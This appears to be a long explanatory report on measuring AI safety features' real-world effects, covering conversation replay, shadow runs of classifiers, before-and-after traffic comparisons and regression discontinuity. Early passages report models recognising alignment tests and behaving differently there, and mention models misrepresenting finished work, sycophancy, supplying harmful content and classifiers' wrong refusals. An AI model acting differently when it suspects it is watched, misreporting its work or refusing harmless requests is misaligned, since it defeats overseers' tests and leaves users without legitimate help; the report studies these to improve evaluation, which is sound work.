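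The team also searched the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. In real conversations, the model explicitly considered whether it was in an alignment test 0.018% of the time. In conventional alignment tests, it did so 1.2% to 26.8% of the time, depending on the group of tests. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of alignment tests. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure.

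These results are for GPT-5.2, and newer models may be better at recognizing tests. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found more evaluation awareness and concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how realistic the test was. Misbehavior fell from 55.4% with Sol to zero with Astra in one staged scenario, but only by a factor of two or three in realistic work environments. Astra may have recognized the staged scenario as a test, or its training may have helped most in situations like that one. In either case, the more realistic tests better indicate how much users will benefit.

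### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can replay public conversations but not OpenAI's private ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a behavior 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance.

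In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that with public data, the errors for the six behaviors most connected to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, were about 37 times as large as for the others. Hiding the model's private reasoning from the grader, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error on misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, so old conversations were a bigger problem than missing reasoning. The comparison of hidden and visible reasoning covers behaviors whose intent the grader could at least guess from the response.

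WildChat would be especially poor for testing a feature that ends abusive conversations. About 67% of the sampled conversations contained only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so few could contain abuse that continued through several attempts to redirect the user. An outside researcher could more easily use WildChat to study how models respond to a first mention of suicide, if enough of its users were willing to share such conversations.

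Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 conversation openings from WildChat, then asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes tests, the rankings from the two tests were nearly identical. The researchers aren't sure why such different tests agree, but both may mostly detect common faults, such as making things up. They also caution that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models.

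### One opening, two responses

To evaluate a single feature, a company can replay the same conversation opening with and without it, using the response without it as the baseline. If the feature is an instruction or a product component, both runs can use the same model and differ only in that feature. Each pair of responses shares a person, a history and a message, whereas the two groups in an A/B test contain different people.

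Pairing can greatly reduce the number of observations needed. In the earlier example, a feature cuts the share of bad responses to crisis messages from 10% to 5%, and an A/B test needs about 430 triggered users in each group. With replay, about 155 openings would be enough if the feature fixed some bad responses and never spoiled a good one. But models' responses are partly random, so an opening that gets a bad response on one run may get a good one on the next. If bad responses occurred entirely at random, the company would need about 430 openings, each answered once with the feature and once without. The company would still have to find those openings among the conversations of several hundred thousand users.

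Running both versions in the same simulation also cancels some of its errors. If the simulation makes both versions of the model slightly too cautious, the difference between them may still be about right. That won't work if the simulation prevents a behavior altogether, because then neither version will show it.

Replay can produce both potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), when Y is the quality of the model's next response, but neither when Y is what the person does next. Suppose a user mentioned suicide, received a vague reply, wrote "never mind" and left. A new version might offer a helpline and ask whether the person is safe. The log can't show how the user would have answered that reply, because "never mind" was a reaction to the old one.

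A company could have another model play the user for the rest of the conversation, but the results would then reflect how that model imagines a suicidal person would respond. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, though they were forecasting the model's misbehavior, not whether anyone called a helpline. A company can therefore use replay to answer the third of the five questions, whether the model acts as its designers intended, but can learn almost nothing from it about the fourth, whether anyone benefits.

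### Continuing conversations that went wrong

Anthropic uses replay for a harder test, in which a newer Claude model continues real conversations partway through. In these conversations, users described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles. Users had shared them through the feedback button, and older Claude models had handled some of them badly. The newer model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to correct earlier mistakes.

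Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. A simpler test would not have shown most of this difference. When Anthropic gave the models a single message that showed clear risk, with no earlier conversation, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and Opus 4.1 97.2%.

The percentages measure how well a model recovers from an older model's mistakes, and they can't be used to estimate how often Claude responds well in ordinary use. In a real conversation with Opus 4.5, the model would have written the earlier replies too, and might not have made those mistakes. People who press a feedback button may also differ from other users in crisis. Anthropic ran the test without the standing instructions Claude normally receives in the company's app, so the test can't show whether those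 instructions help.

A model that recovers well from one problem may recover badly from another. Anthropic ran a similar test on a broad set of older conversations to see whether its models would correct earlier sycophancy. Opus 4.5 did so only 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Anthropic attributes Haiku 4.5's higher rate to training that emphasized pushing back, which users can find excessive, and thinks Opus 4.5's low rate reflects a trade-off between warmth and frankness.

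### Claude with and without an exit

In *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, independent researcher Mehta (2026) tried a with-and-without comparison on the conversation-ending feature, using 208 conversations between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scripted users. In 96 conversations, Claude had a tool for ending the conversation and a short paragraph of rules based on Anthropic's public description. In the other 112, it had neither. The table shows how often Claude ended the conversation when it had the tool.

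| What the scripted user did | Conversations Claude ended |
|---|---|
| Asked Claude to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Kept pushing for harmful content | 8 of 16 |
| Sent pointless messages over and over | 2 of 8 |
| Was rude while working on a task | 2 of 12 |
| Insulted Claude | 0 of 16 |
| Claimed authority over Claude | 0 of 12 |
| Put emotional pressure on Claude to stay | 0 of 12 |
| Was in distress and begged Claude not to leave | 0 of 8 |

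Claude never abandoned a user in distress, as the rules require. It never left over insults either, which Mehta sees as a gap between the policy and the model's behavior. But the insults were fairly mild, and in one published excerpt Claude kept writing the haiku the user asked for. Staying may have been correct, because leaving is meant to be a last resort.

In two of the 16 conversations with persistent harmful requests, Claude provided the harmful information and never used the tool for leaving. Mehta attributes this to Claude having judged the request acceptable at the start. The tool adds no protection if the model doesn't recognize a reason to leave.

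The comparison without the tool tested whether being able to leave changes how Claude talks. A second copy of the same model rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. With the tool, Claude scored 0.47 points higher on appeasement toward users who insulted it (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.92) and 0.44 points higher toward those who pushed for harmful content (0.06 to 0.88). Across all scenarios, the increase was 0.07 points, and the interval included zero. The two larger differences are weak evidence because, with eight kinds of user and nine ratings, chance alone would produce three or four differences whose intervals exclude zero.

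The sample was also small. Zero departures in eight distress conversations are compatible with a true rate as high as 31%, and those eight came from only two scripts. The scripted users sent their next message whatever Claude had just said, so the test, like replay, can't show how people would react. Mehta also gave Claude the rules and the tool together, so the results can't separate their effects. The test covered a single model in a simple setup, while Anthropic's own product may combine the tool with different instructions and training. The design is still worth copying, and a company could run it on real openings, with thousands of conversations and human graders.

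### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, a company runs a feature on live traffic and records what the feature would have done, without letting it act. Penda Health's shadow mode did this only for the control group. A company can also run a feature silently for everyone before letting it act, mainly to find out how often it would interfere.

Anthropic has done this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It tested the first version on a fixed sample of past traffic instead of running it live. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

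That increase amounts to 19 conversations. If Anthropic applied the classifiers to the same 5,000 conversations and kept Claude's own answers fixed, the classifiers could only have added refusals, so chance can't explain the rise. The size of the increase across all traffic would still be uncertain, but it would probably be between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Testing the two refusal rates as if they came from separate groups of conversations would lose the advantage of comparing the same conversations with and without the classifiers.

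*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow run of a newer version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A first stage that used little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the original system. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since one is an increase in a sample of conversations and the other is a share of all queries. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. Much of the drop may therefore come from different thresholds or ways of measuring rather than the new design.

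Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries, some of which may have been dangerous. The figure is therefore an upper limit on wrong refusals. On a service with 100 million queries a day, that would be at most 50,000 wrong refusals a day.

The shadow run doesn't measure how much harm the classifiers would prevent, because it doesn't reveal the dangerous queries they missed, and Claude would have refused some of the flagged ones anyway. Anthropic had to measure protection separately, by having people and automated systems try to get around the classifiers. A shadow run also can't show how people respond to being blocked. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request several times, so the number of flags could rise once blocking is turned on.

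A shadow run of conversation ending could measure how many abusive messages the feature would spare Claude in a chat, which a live feature can't do because the chat ends. Claude would silently record the point at which it would have ended the chat, the chat would continue, and the company could count the abusive messages that follow. The shadow run still wouldn't show whether the user would have opened a new chat and continued the abuse.

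Running a crisis feature silently raises an ethical problem that replay mostly avoids, because the detector may flag someone who is in danger right now while the company does nothing. Before starting, the company should decide whether it will help any of the people flagged, even if doing so spoils part of the measurement.

### Reweighting old logs

Another method tries to estimate what people would have done under a new policy from what they did under the old one. Léon Bottou and colleagues used this idea in 2013 to study changes to online advertising systems, in work that Williams and colleagues cite as a precedent for theirs. The old system has to have made its choices partly at random, with known probabilities. The analyst then gives more weight to the logged cases in which it happened to do what the new system would do more often:

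estimated outcome under the new policy = average of y × π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

Here x is the situation, a is the action the old system took, and y is what happened afterward. π_old(a | x) and π_new(a | x) are the probabilities that the old and new systems would take that action in that situation. The method is called inverse-propensity weighting because it divides by the old system's probability, or propensity. The ratio works like the one in importance sampling, but here it corrects for the behavior of a system that real people used.

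Suppose a chatbot shows a helpline banner in a random 20% of the conversations that mention suicide, and the company wants to know what would happen if it showed the banner in 80%. The company weights each logged conversation with a banner by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each one without a banner by 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If 12% of people who saw the banner later said they had contacted someone for help, compared with 8% of the others, the estimate for the new policy is 11.2%. Unlike replay, this method uses real people's reactions.

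Reweighting works well for a banner because there are only two possible actions. A chatbot's response is a long series of choices, and its weight is the product of the new-to-old probability ratios for every token, so small differences multiply. Suppose the new model typically makes each token about 20% more or less likely than the old one did, independently of the others. Over a 300-token response, most weights would be close to zero and a few would be enormous. A million logged responses would carry about as much information as six responses from the new model.

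Analysts can limit the largest weights, but that biases the estimate toward the old model's behavior. Shorter responses also help. Analysts can also treat all responses of one type, such as those that mention a helpline, as a single action, but they must then assume that the differences within each type don't matter.

No adjustment helps if the old model never did what the new one does. Before August 2025, Claude couldn't end a conversation, so π_old for that action was zero and the logs from that period, however large, contain no cases to reweight. A detector that always acts above a fixed score causes the same problem, because the logs then contain no conversations above that score in which it didn't act. To use this method later, a company has to randomize some of the feature's actions from the start and record the probabilities, which amounts to running a small randomized experiment on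 its users.

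## Comparing live traffic before and after a change

A company that has released a feature to everyone can still compare traffic from before and after the release. Unlike replay, this comparison captures how real people respond to the new behavior, but it also captures everything else that changed between the two periods.

### OpenAI's October 2025 report

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the model's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results for three kinds of conversation.

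| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Desired responses in automated tests, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

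Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. Of those users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

The live-traffic figures come closest to showing what users got, but they are the least documented. OpenAI didn't publish their starting rates, sample sizes or confidence intervals. With a 65% fall, undesired responses could have gone from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

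Around the time it released the new model, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. For suicide and self-harm, the company attributes the 65% fall to both the improved model and the additional safeguards.

Rerouting conversations between models could lower a model's rate of undesired responses even if no model improved. Suppose a model handles 1,000 difficult conversations and responds badly in 20% of them. If the company then also sends it 2,000 easier conversations, and it responds badly in 5% of those, its overall rate falls to 10%. If the rerouted conversations were harder than the original 1,000, the rate would rise.

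The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the other comparisons used the August 15 version of GPT-5. In the automated tests, undesired responses fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and self-harm, and 94% for emotional reliance. If the August model was at least as good as GPT-4o, the clinicians should have seen at least as large an improvement on the same conversations, but they saw a smaller one. They may have rated different conversations or applied a stricter standard, or the August model may have been worse than GPT-4o in these situations.

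Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's choice of test cases, which were ones where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A test built from one model's failures favors any other model. If two models each fail on their own random 10% of messages, the first will score near 0% on a test made up of its own failures, and the second will score around 90%.

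OpenAI also used the same written definitions of good and bad responses to train and evaluate the model. The automated scores therefore partly measure how well the model learned those definitions. The A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had the same problem. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check.

Those ratings cover about 1,800 responses, and pairs of clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of them. Two raters who each made random mistakes on 15% of responses would agree about 75% of the time. Random mistakes would make the improvement look smaller than it was, because they add false complaints about both models' good responses. But OpenAI says experts sometimes disagree about what the best response is, and in those cases there is no single correct rating.

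All of these results describe what the model wrote. They help answer the third of the five questions, whether the model acted as its designers intended, but they don't show whether anyone called a helpline or felt better. The prevalence figures can't show that either, because OpenAI gave them for only one point in time. Platformer hoped the company would release updated data within a year to show whether the harms had become less common.

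The closest thing so far to a before-and-after comparison of live traffic is the rates that Williams and colleagues published in 2026. Besides the jump in encouragement of emotional reliance, they reported that responses reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These figures cover ChatGPT's Thinking models, not the default model that OpenAI updated in October, so they don't show that the October gains disappeared. They are also shares of all responses, which can rise just because more people bring up the subject.

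### The May 2026 update

OpenAI's next major update on this subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), included no live-traffic figures. It describes changes meant to address risks that become clear only over time. One is a "safety summary", a short note about worrying things a user said earlier, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations for a limited period.

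In internal tests that imitated high-risk situations, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. When the risk was spread across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harming others. OpenAI didn't publish the scores behind these percentages. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, which would still leave most responses unsafe.

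OpenAI also evaluated the summaries more than 4,000 times, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

A before-and-after comparison would be unusually difficult for this feature. A grader who reads one conversation can't see a risk that builds up over several, so the company would have to link each user's earlier conversations to find the old model's failures. Once the summaries exist, the company will also recognize more conversations as risky, so its count of them could rise even if users hadn't changed.

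### What can imitate an effect

A release often coincides with other events that affect how people use a product. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, Google, 2026) lists marketing campaigns, press coverage and seasonal demand. OpenAI's comparison ran from mid-August into October, when many students return to school. Students' requests for essay help wouldn't affect the rate of bad responses to crisis messages, but students under stress might change the mix of those messages.

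Growth in a platform's overall traffic can also be mistaken for the effect of a change. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) tracked visits from ChatGPT to web pages, some of which their owner had adapted so that chatbots would cite them. Total visits rose 38-fold between the lowest day in January 2026 and the highest day in May, but only 5.7-fold when the analysis compared whole months. Visits to the adapted pages grew 6.1-fold, while visits to the other pages grew 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was sending more people to websites in general. Relative to the other pages, the adapted ones grew 1.75-fold.

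A company may also revise its definitions or its grader. OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with those from October, when it estimated that 30 in every 100,000 messages showed heightened emotional attachment. In March 2026, the rate of responses encouraging emotional reliance was 32 per 100,000. If both counts had used the same definition and the same users, almost every message showing heightened attachment would have received a response encouraging reliance. The two systems were probably counting different things. A lab can avoid this problem by running one frozen grader on conversations from both periods, as Williams and colleagues did when they recalculated some of GPT-5's test scores after a change of grader. To do this, the lab must keep at least a sample of the old conversations.

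A company can also see a false effect when it makes a change in response to an unusually bad week. Suppose it normally receives about 20 complaints a week about some behavior, gets 32 one week by chance, and releases a fix. It should expect about 20 the following week even if the fix does nothing, and that drop will look like a 38% improvement. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Leaving the bad week out of the baseline removes most of the problem.

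Rates vary even without any such event. When Williams and colleagues measured misbehavior week by week, the median variation within a single model's deployment was larger than the median variation between one model and the next. For a typical behavior, an analyst could therefore find a difference as large as the one between successive models just by choosing which weeks to compare. The pattern reversed above the 75th percentile, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

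Some of the variation within a deployment came from OpenAI updating its models' instructions between releases, but some must have been chance. The GPT-5 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If each conversation supplied one response, a behavior that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 responses would appear less than once a week on average.

### Interrupted time series

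One way to separate a feature's effect from a gradual trend is to measure the outcome many times before and after the release. In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a line to the earlier measurements, extends it past the release, and checks whether the later ones depart from it:

Y_t = a + b × t + c × D_t + d × D_t × t + error

t is the number of weeks since the release (negative before it), and D_t is 0 before the release and 1 afterward. b is the trend before the release, c is the jump at the release, and d is the change in the trend afterward.

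Suppose the rate of bad responses to crisis messages falls steadily from 10.0% to 8.2% over the ten weeks before a release, then from 7.0% to 5.2% over the next ten. The average falls from 9.1% to 6.1%, so comparing the averages would suggest that the feature cut the rate by 3 percentage points. But the rate was already falling by 0.2 points a week and would have reached 8.0% in the week of the release. The feature lowered it to 7.0%, so c is −1 point and d is zero. The existing trend accounts for the other 2 points.

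This method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used it to study a forum for people with AI partners around August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o. A jump in the forum's mood therefore couldn't be attributed to either change alone.

A result is less likely to be a coincidence if it comes from studying many events. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 19 occasions on which a company changed or shut down an AI companion, drawn from a list of 30 that includes OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o and its rerouting of sensitive conversations. The analysis covered 7.1 million posts and comments from related Reddit forums, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. To account for broader shifts in mood, the statistical model also included daily measurements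 from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

In an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by 10.1%, and the odds of suicidal expression by 11.5%. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% when the change removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or the ability to role-play romance. Stress increased by 5.8%, and this increase faded by about 0.4% a day.

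These results matter for safety features because a feature can itself cause the disruption. Some users complained that OpenAI's rerouting interrupted established conversations and moved them away from models they preferred. A company that measured only the new model's responses would miss any distress the rerouting caused.

But the study probably overstates the average effect. Do and colleagues included a change only if it removed a companion entirely or users had publicly objected to it, so the analysis leaves out other changes that drew no public objection. A disruption may also attract different people to a forum, which could change the average post even if no one's mental health got worse. And some changes rolled out gradually or without an announcement, which makes it hard to say when the "after" period began.

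### Difference-in-differences

If a feature reaches some countries or products later than others, those still waiting can show what would have happened without it. The analyst subtracts the change where the feature is missing from the change where it is present:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose a company launches a crisis feature in Canada but not yet in Australia. Bad responses fall from 10% to 6% in Canada and from 9% to 8% in Australia. Subtracting Australia's 1-point drop from Canada's 4-point drop gives an estimated effect of a 3-percentage-point drop. This estimate assumes that without the feature, Canada's rate would have changed by the same number of points as Australia's, but the two countries don't need to start at the same rate.

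For rare outcomes, the conclusion can depend heavily on whether "parallel" means equal changes in percentage points or equal percentage changes. If Australia's rate had fallen from 2% to 1%, the formula would still give a drop of 3 points. But Australia's rate would have halved without the feature, and Canada's fell by only 40% with it. An analyst who expected equal percentage changes would conclude that the feature had made Canada's rate 20% higher than it would otherwise have been. The company should choose the scale before seeing the results, preferably by checking on which scale the two countries' rates moved in parallel in the past.

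*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used a staggered release of this kind. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia. Petitions in all four countries followed similar trends before the release and again once Australia had the tool, which makes it less likely that a lasting difference between the countries explains the gap during those 11 weeks.

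The tool made the median petition 54 words longer, an increase of about half, and gave petitions a more complex and varied vocabulary. Independent raters also judged petitions from people with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). A crisis feature whose responses clinicians prefer could likewise fail to improve outcomes.

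When a company releases a feature to all users at once, researchers sometimes use a competitor's users as the comparison group. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compared 945 households that used ChatGPT with 429 that used Google's Gemini after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search function to everyone. ChatGPT use rose without a detectable fall in ordinary web searches. The comparison would be unreliable if Google changed Gemini in the same weeks, which becomes more likely as companies release updates more often.

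A feature's rules can also create a comparison group. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, cite ordinary Reddit forums but not those marked as adult content. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) therefore used the adult forums as a baseline for the others. A company could similarly compare 17-year-olds, who are covered by a parental alert, with 18-year-olds, who aren't. But many people leave school or move out around that age, so the two groups might have behaved differently anyway.

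The choice of comparison group can substantially change the estimated effect. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimated that posts in forums for factual questions rose by 5.1% relative to other forums after ChatGPT's launch, and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. Earlier studies of the launch had found falls of 8.3% in Reddit advice forums and 25% on the programming site Stack Overflow. The studies used different comparison groups, so it's hard to tell how much of this variation is real. Some of it may be, since people could have turned to ChatGPT for code sooner than for other questions.

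Checking earlier trends can reveal a bad comparison, as in the web-page study. Between July and December 2025, before the study's main comparison starts, visits to the adapted pages fell by about a third, while visits to the other pages fell by about two-thirds. The two groups were already following different trends, so the 1.75-fold advantage may not be due to the changes the owner made.

If everyone gets a new model at once, Tribbia proposes comparing people by how much they stood to gain from it. Someone who mostly writes code benefits more from a model that is better at coding than someone who mostly writes fiction. The analyst measures each person's mix of tasks before the release, so that the new model can't influence it, and calculates

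exposure = sum over tasks of (person's earlier share of the task × model's quality at it)

People with more exposure should then change more. In simulated data with a known effect, this method recovered 81% to 88% of the effect, but Tribbia hasn't tested it on real users. The method would be risky for evaluating a crisis feature because the people most exposed would be those who had talked about suicide before the release. Severe distress often passes, so many of them would have improved without the feature.

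### When a model disappears

Sometimes users lose access to a model because of an outside event and later regain it. If traffic changes when they lose access and changes back when they regain it, that is better evidence of the model's effect than a change after a single release, because a coincidence would have to happen twice, in opposite directions.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a U.S. export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of their proposed code changes that a project accepted within a week. Hua compared each programmer's results across periods with and without access to Fable 5 and subtracted day-to-day changes that affected everyone.

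Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also compared two periods in which nobody had Fable 5, the weeks before its release and the suspension. The difference should have been zero, but the estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). Chance could explain this difference, but it is larger in magnitude than the estimated effect of access.

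The acceptance rate had little room to rise, because these programmers' projects had already accepted 93% of their changes before the release. In a sample of 2,019 changes from the study, the programmers themselves had approved 95%. So the study can't rule out that Fable 5 wrote better code. Many users also didn't return to Fable 5 after the suspension. It was named in 82% of their changes before and only 27% afterward, which weakens any comparison based on access.

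*Beyond Code* (2025), which studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, had a similar problem because some Italians used virtual private networks to get around the ban. If a fifth of users did so, and the ban had no effect on them, the measured effect would be four-fifths of the effect on those who lost access.

A company could learn from its own accidents in the same way. Suppose a faulty update silently disables a crisis feature for six hours on a service with 100 million weekly users, 150,000 of whom trigger it each week. If those 150,000 were spread evenly over the week, about 5,400 would fall within the outage, far more than the 430 needed to detect a drop in bad responses from 10% to 5%. The company could compare their conversations with those from the same hours in neighboring weeks. This works only if the fault didn't affect the rest of the product and someone recorded exactly when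 it started and ended.

### Thresholds

Many features act when a detector's score passes a fixed threshold. Anthropic, for example, uses a small classifier to decide when to show a banner with crisis resources on Claude.ai. Suppose a company shows such a banner at a score of 0.80 but not at 0.79. People on either side of that line are probably very similar, but only those above it see the banner. Regression discontinuity uses this jump to estimate the banner's effect:

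effect at the threshold = (Y just above − Y just below) / (X just above − X just below)

Suppose a banner appears when a message scores above a threshold, and 11% of people just above the threshold later say they contacted someone for help, compared with 9% just below. If everyone above the threshold sees the banner and no one below does, the effect is 2 percentage points. In practice, some people below the threshold will see it for another reason, such as a later message with a higher score. If 90% see it above the threshold and 10% below, the effect on people whose banner depended on the threshold is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in the share who saw the banner, which is 0.02/0.80, or 2.5 percentage points.

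The company can use data it already has, without withholding the banner at random, but it needs many borderline cases. Detecting a rise from 9% to 11% takes about 3,500 people on each side of the threshold even in a simple comparison, and more once the analyst accounts for how the outcome changes with the score. Including people with scores further from the threshold makes the sample larger but the two sides less alike.

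*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the method to 412 million Facebook comments from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if it scored above one threshold, and deleted it and warned its author if it scored above a second, higher threshold. The study used each user's first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, and gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold.

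Among people without a recent violation, deletion reduced how many of their comments Facebook hid or deleted over the next seven days by 0.117 (95% confidence interval 0.084 to 0.151), about half the average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. Deletion also reduced the number of comments they posted that week by 4.6, compared with an average of 13. By 28 days, the effect on commenting was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but the effect on violations remained, so people had apparently returned to commenting while breaking the rules less often.

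In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion also prevented about 0.9 later violations, almost all by people other than the deleted comment's author. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on users or threads.

Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the study measures the effect of deletion and a warning compared with hiding. The result applies only to borderline comments. As with Twitter's prompts, a violation reworded to escape detection would have counted as an improvement.

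The method assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold. If a score of 0.80 also moved the conversation to a more cautious model, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the model and the banner. The method would also fail if people could control which side of the threshold they fell on, for instance by learning which words trigger the banner. An unusual cluster of scores just below 0.80 would be a warning sign of this.

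### Outcomes that should not change

With any of these methods, an analyst can run the same comparison on an outcome the feature shouldn't affect. If bad medical advice falls by 20% in the week a crisis feature launches, the grader may have become more lenient, or the company may have changed something else.

The outcome has to be one that the update doesn't affect, which is hard to guarantee when the feature comes from training. OpenAI aimed its October update at mental health, but the addendum shows that the new model also improved in other areas. On a test of sexually exploitative content, unsafe responses fell from 21.5% to 9.0%. Across the nine categories unrelated to mental health, unsafe responses fell by a median of 26%. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI had before the August release, they fell by 44% and 47%. Some of that improvement may have come from the model becoming more cautious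 in general. That caution may also have worsened its responses to harmless requests, which these tests didn't measure.

A safer choice is something users do before the model can influence them. The share of new users whose first message mentions suicide can't depend on how ChatGPT answers it. If that share jumps when a feature launches, the company knows that its users or its detector changed. Returning users are less suitable because they may have learned what to write from an earlier response.

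Analysts can also repeat the comparison using a false release date. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested whether programmers' output jumped after three Claude releases, then repeated the test for August 2025, which it treated as a month with no launch. None of the releases had a statistically significant effect. By the last release, however, only 36 programmers at the company still had a month without recorded AI use, which left almost no comparison group.

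## What logging and privacy rules leave out

Every comparison so far needs past conversations, and a company can read, keep or link only some of them. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which forecasts a new model's behavior by replaying past conversations, is a well-documented example. Williams and colleagues left out conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats and employees' conversations. They also left out all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. Finally, they excluded conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. They write that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

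The missing conversations probably differ from the rest. Someone who wants to talk about suicide may prefer a chat that isn't saved in the account history. An employee using a business subscription to draft contracts will rarely mention suicide. Someone being threatened may upload a screenshot of the threat, and the attachment alone would exclude that conversation.

OpenAI also removed account identifiers before the analysis, which protects people but prevents anyone from using the data to follow one person from week to week. Researchers therefore can't use it to count how many abusive messages a user sends in the week after a chatbot ends a conversation, which is one of the better measures of a conversation-ending feature. Even a company that keeps identifiers usually can't tell that two accounts belong to one person, and it can't see what that person asks a competitor's chatbot. Chat logs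 also don't record whether someone called a helpline after closing the app.

### Putting limits on the hidden part

A company can still work out how far the missing traffic could change a result. Suppose it can read 60% of its traffic, where it finds 10 failures per 100,000 conversations. Writing h for the unknown rate in the other 40%,

overall rate = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × h

If the company assumes that h lies between zero and three times the visible rate, the overall rate lies between 6 and 18 per 100,000. The upper limit depends on the assumed factor of three. Without an assumption about h, the overall failure rate could be 40%.

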